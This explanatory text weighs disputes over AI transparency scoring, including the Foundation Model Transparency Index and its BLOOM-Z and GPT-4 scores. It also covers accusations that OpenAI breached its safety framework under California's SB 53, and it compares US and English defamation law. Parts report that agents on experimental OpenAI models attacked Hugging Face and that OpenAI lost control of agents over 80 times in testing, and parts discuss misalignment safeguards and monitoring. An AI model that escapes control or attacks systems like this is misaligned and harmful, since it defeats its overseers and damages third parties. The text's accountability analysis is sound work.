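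The critics also object that more than ten indicators make no sense for a research project. One covers the share of a model's applications in each market sector, which nobody can know about a model that anyone can download and run privately. An assessor could mark such indicators "not applicable" and calculate the percentage from the rest. If BLOOM-Z failed ten of them, excluding those ten would raise its score from 53 out of 100 to 53 out of 90, or 59%.

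The critics' "corrected" score for BLOOM-Z is much higher, at 85, but it combines different kinds of correction. By their count, the index team wrongly withheld at least seven points for information that is in the model's licence. Restoring those points would correct how the team applied its rules, while excusing BLOOM-Z from inapplicable questions would change the rules. Two separate totals would let readers accept one correction and reject the other.

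The critics write that an index from the research community's perspective would give GPT-4 a 0, not 48. They reach 0 by replacing the criterion, so a reader who accepts the index's indicators has no reason to accept their number. Even by a researcher's standard, 0 is hard to defend, because OpenAI published GPT-4's results on many exams and released software for running evaluations. The critics reached their 85 for BLOOM-Z by rescoring it on the index's own indicators, so comparing that score with their 0 for GPT-4 would be misleading.

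The critics come closer to a real objection about judgment when they point out that GPT-4 received half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", although OpenAI disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model. A second scorer could test this objection by applying the published definitions to OpenAI's documents. If GPT-4 still earned half the points, the scoring would be correct and the definitions too easy to satisfy.

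### Ties, corrections and replies

The four critics state near the beginning that they worked on the BLOOM-Z project or belong to institutions that did. This matters little for the computing-power objection, which anyone can check, but more for the criterion, because people who built a fully open model have an interest in a standard that rewards openness. Their argument could still be right, but readers should look for support from researchers without that interest.

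The critics later corrected a factual mistake in their critique. In the copy in Lambert (2023), *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, which appears to be the earlier version, they accuse the index of failing to distinguish models with downloadable weights from those without. The index did award a point for full access to the model. In the EleutherAI version, the critics acknowledge this and say they "regret the oversight".

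Other differences between the two versions are unexplained. The corrected score for BLOOM-Z is 87 in Lambert's copy and 85 on EleutherAI's blog. The blog version also omits a passage about indicators on the pay and location of data workers, but keeps a later sentence that refers back to it with "We've already mentioned". Critics who demand good records from an assessor should also log changes to their own critiques.

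In one of two replies quoted in the critique, the index team said that releasing weights helps a developer earn points on six indicators, not one. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned points on five of the six even though OpenAI hadn't released its weights. So the team's statement was true but didn't address the objection, which was about how much extra credit a developer gets for releasing weights.

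The team also said it would award points to a developer that says it doesn't store or sell user data. The critics consider it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim everything someone might ask about. Both positions are coherent, but an assessor who scores silence as zero should warn readers that a developer may never have thought of the question.

Lambert adds that Shayne Longpre, who co-wrote the index, privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said that the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite them. This is a critic's account of a private conversation, so it carries less weight than the quoted replies. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) later published *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* in a peer-reviewed journal. Peer review can find errors in a method but can't settle how many points open weights deserve.

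The 2025 edition addresses some of the objections.

| Objection in 2023 | The 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Release of weights and data earns only 3 points | Open weights and outside access to data earn one point each, and a description detailed enough to replicate the data earns another |
| Some topics count several times, and researchers have no agreed tests of "trustworthiness" | One set of indicators on risks replaces the separate sets on risks, limitations and trustworthiness |
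| The index really evaluates companies, not models | The team describes it as a measure of AI companies, and Hugging Face is not among the 13 it scored |
| Readers can't see how much scores changed after talks with developers | The team publishes the average change |
| Nobody can reliably detect AI-written text | An indicator on detecting machine-generated content remains |

Wan and colleagues say they based the new indicators on recent research, changes in the industry and lessons from the original set. The critique may have been one of those lessons, but the timing doesn't prove it. The team improved its records and clarified its purpose but kept its view of how much release should count, which is a legitimate response to a disagreement about values.

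A later result weakens the claim that the index is biased against open research. StarCoder, a model from the open research project BigCode, got the top score of 85 on the same indicators in 2024, after its developers wrote a report for the index. This doesn't address the complaint that small projects may not have the staff time to write such reports.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 over its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied. To assess the accusation, a reader has to establish what OpenAI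 did, then what its framework required, before judging whether there was a breach.

Most of the facts about OpenAI's conduct come from the company itself. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI is treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a first for any of its releases. OpenAI did this as a precaution, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI was monitoring how its own staff used the model, but only after the fact, so the monitoring couldn't stop a harmful action. The company says such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document that assesses whether its protections are sufficient.

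OpenAI also says it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

The text in dispute is a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cyber capability, one column lists safeguards, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. That entry doesn't mention autonomy, but in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI writes that a model could escape its controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI says it meant this condition to apply to the safeguards too. It calls the wording ambiguous and promised in the system card to clarify it in a later version.

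| Reading of the framework | Support in the text | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability is enough to require the safeguards (Midas Project) | The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy | A breach, if OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale" |
| The model must also have long-range autonomy (OpenAI) | OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the risk described beside them involves autonomy | No breach, if the model lacked that ability |
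| OpenAI may rely on a lack of autonomy, but has to argue this in a Safeguards Report | The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can show protection against a misaligned model | A breach, if OpenAI wrote no such report |

More of the text has an effect under the third reading than under the other two. OpenAI can still make its argument, but through the framework's procedure. OpenAI told Nolan that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the substitute tests' result, so the company may have followed much of that procedure in substance.

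An outside commentary from April 2025 also gives the Midas Project some support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which shows how one careful reader understood the text before the dispute began. Drafts or internal messages from the same month could similarly support OpenAI's account of what it intended.

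The Midas Project has the better argument about the wording, but that doesn't make "OpenAI broke the law" a finding. A court would first have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 bound OpenAI to follow in February, and then how to treat an ambiguous promise. California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A careful writer could put the case like this:

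OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity and acknowledged that its internal monitoring was not adequate for a Safeguards Report. Its framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of such models. OpenAI says this requirement applies only to models with long-range autonomy. We think the framework contains no such exception and that OpenAI therefore failed to follow it. No court has ruled on the question.

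The Midas Project is less careful in its own account. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* discusses the case under the heading "Evading the rules", which implies intent, while the evidence is equally consistent with bad drafting. Fortune revised its article the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to make clear that the company disputes the accusation.

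### Two later accusations

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second accusation, which is easier to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI published a separate document for SB 53 in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to assigning it a risk tier in each. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

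Anyone can confirm this by reading the three cards. It is a breach if OpenAI promised to publish the tiers, but may not be if it promised only to assign them, because it could have done that privately. OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. In that reply, OpenAI described how the two documents relate but didn't say whether the tiers exist. The company could end much of the dispute by publishing the tiers with their original dates.

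California itself sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over different events. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July cyberattack on Hugging Face by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. On the complaint's first page, the state invokes its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The suit is therefore not proof that the Midas Project was right in February.

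The complaint also mixes factual allegations with conclusions. The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, which could be checked against computer logs. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which a reader could check against the company's letter and its definition of "losing control". It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is a conclusion for the court. The Attorney General's office refers to "OpenAI's unsafe experiments" in a subheading to its press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), as if the court had already ruled.

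### Fact and opinion in American defamation law

Critics who accuse a company of wrongdoing also have to consider defamation law, which lets people and companies sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Courts have long had to separate facts from opinions in these cases.

The leading American case is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). After Michael Milkovich, a high-school wrestling coach in Ohio, testified about a brawl at a match, a newspaper columnist wrote that everyone who attended the match knew in their hearts that Milkovich had lied. The Ohio courts treated the column as protected opinion, but the US Supreme Court allowed the case to continue. It refused to create a constitutional exemption for anything a writer labels an opinion. Courts must instead consider whether a reasonable reader would take the words to state or imply a fact, and whether evidence could prove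 that fact false. The accusation that Milkovich lied under oath met both conditions.

The court explained that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar", because readers assume the speaker knows something that supports the accusation. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, illustrates the problem of undisclosed facts with a man who writes that his neighbour must be an alcoholic. If he gives no reason, readers may infer that he has seen the neighbour drunk. But if he explains that he has seen the neighbour only twice, sitting in the neighbour's garden with a drink, they can see he is guessing.

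American courts therefore usually protect an opinion when the author discloses the facts behind it and those facts are true. But the Supreme Court warned in *Milkovich* that an opinion can still imply a falsehood if the disclosed facts are wrong or incomplete. A critic who quoted OpenAI's safeguards column but left out the sentence about autonomy would run this risk. To win, a prominent company would usually also have to prove that the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

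Courts have applied similar reasoning to ratings. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a Colorado school district's claim against the credit rating agency Moody's, which had called the outlook for the district's debt "negative". The court found the description too vague to prove false, and the district had not identified a specific false fact behind it.

### The honest-opinion defence in England

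In England and Wales, section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013 provides a defence of honest opinion, which has three conditions:

1. The statement was one of opinion.
2. It indicated the basis of the opinion, in general or specific terms.
3. An honest person could have held the opinion on the basis of a fact that existed at the time, or of something that an earlier, legally privileged statement asserted as fact.

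The defence fails if the claimant shows that the author didn't hold the opinion. The author doesn't have to be fair or reasonable, since an honest person can be prejudiced. A company that trades for profit must first show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. If the statement is one of fact rather than opinion, the author generally has to prove that it is substantially true, whereas in an American case about a matter of public concern the claimant usually has to prove that it is false.

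It can be hard to tell a statement of fact from an opinion, as a case from shortly before the Act shows. The science writer Simon Singh had written that there was "not a jot of evidence" for some treatments that the British Chiropractic Association promoted. A judge ruled in 2009 that this was a statement of fact. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2010 because it understood Singh to mean that there was no *worthwhile* evidence, which is an opinion about the quality of studies. An assessor's statement that a company has "no evidence" for a safety claim is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the company cites no tests, which is a statement of fact, or that the company's tests do not support the claim, which is an evaluation.

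### Where good practice differs from the law

Defamation law and good assessment practice both favour a critic who states the facts behind an opinion. But the law decides only whether someone has to pay damages or withdraw a statement, and a lawful critique can be useless to a reader. In England, "Judging by its system card, OpenAI is reckless" might indicate its basis well enough for the defence of honest opinion, though a reader who wanted to check it would still have to search the whole card.

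A vague assessment can be easier to defend in court than a specific one. The school district lost partly because nobody could prove a "negative" outlook false, and the same argument would protect an unexplained D for safety. Publishing a detailed rubric makes a grade easier to challenge, because a company can show that it met the conditions for a C. That may slightly increase the assessor's legal risk, but the purpose of a rubric is to make grades open to correction.

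Legal advice can therefore make an assessment less informative. A cautious lawyer might suggest replacing "OpenAI did not test the model for long-range autonomy" with "We have concerns about OpenAI's approach to autonomy", which is harder to sue over but gives readers nothing they can check. A narrower factual statement is better: "OpenAI states in its system card that it has no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes." It is easier to defend in court because it reports what the company said, and it gives readers more information than either of the other two sentences.
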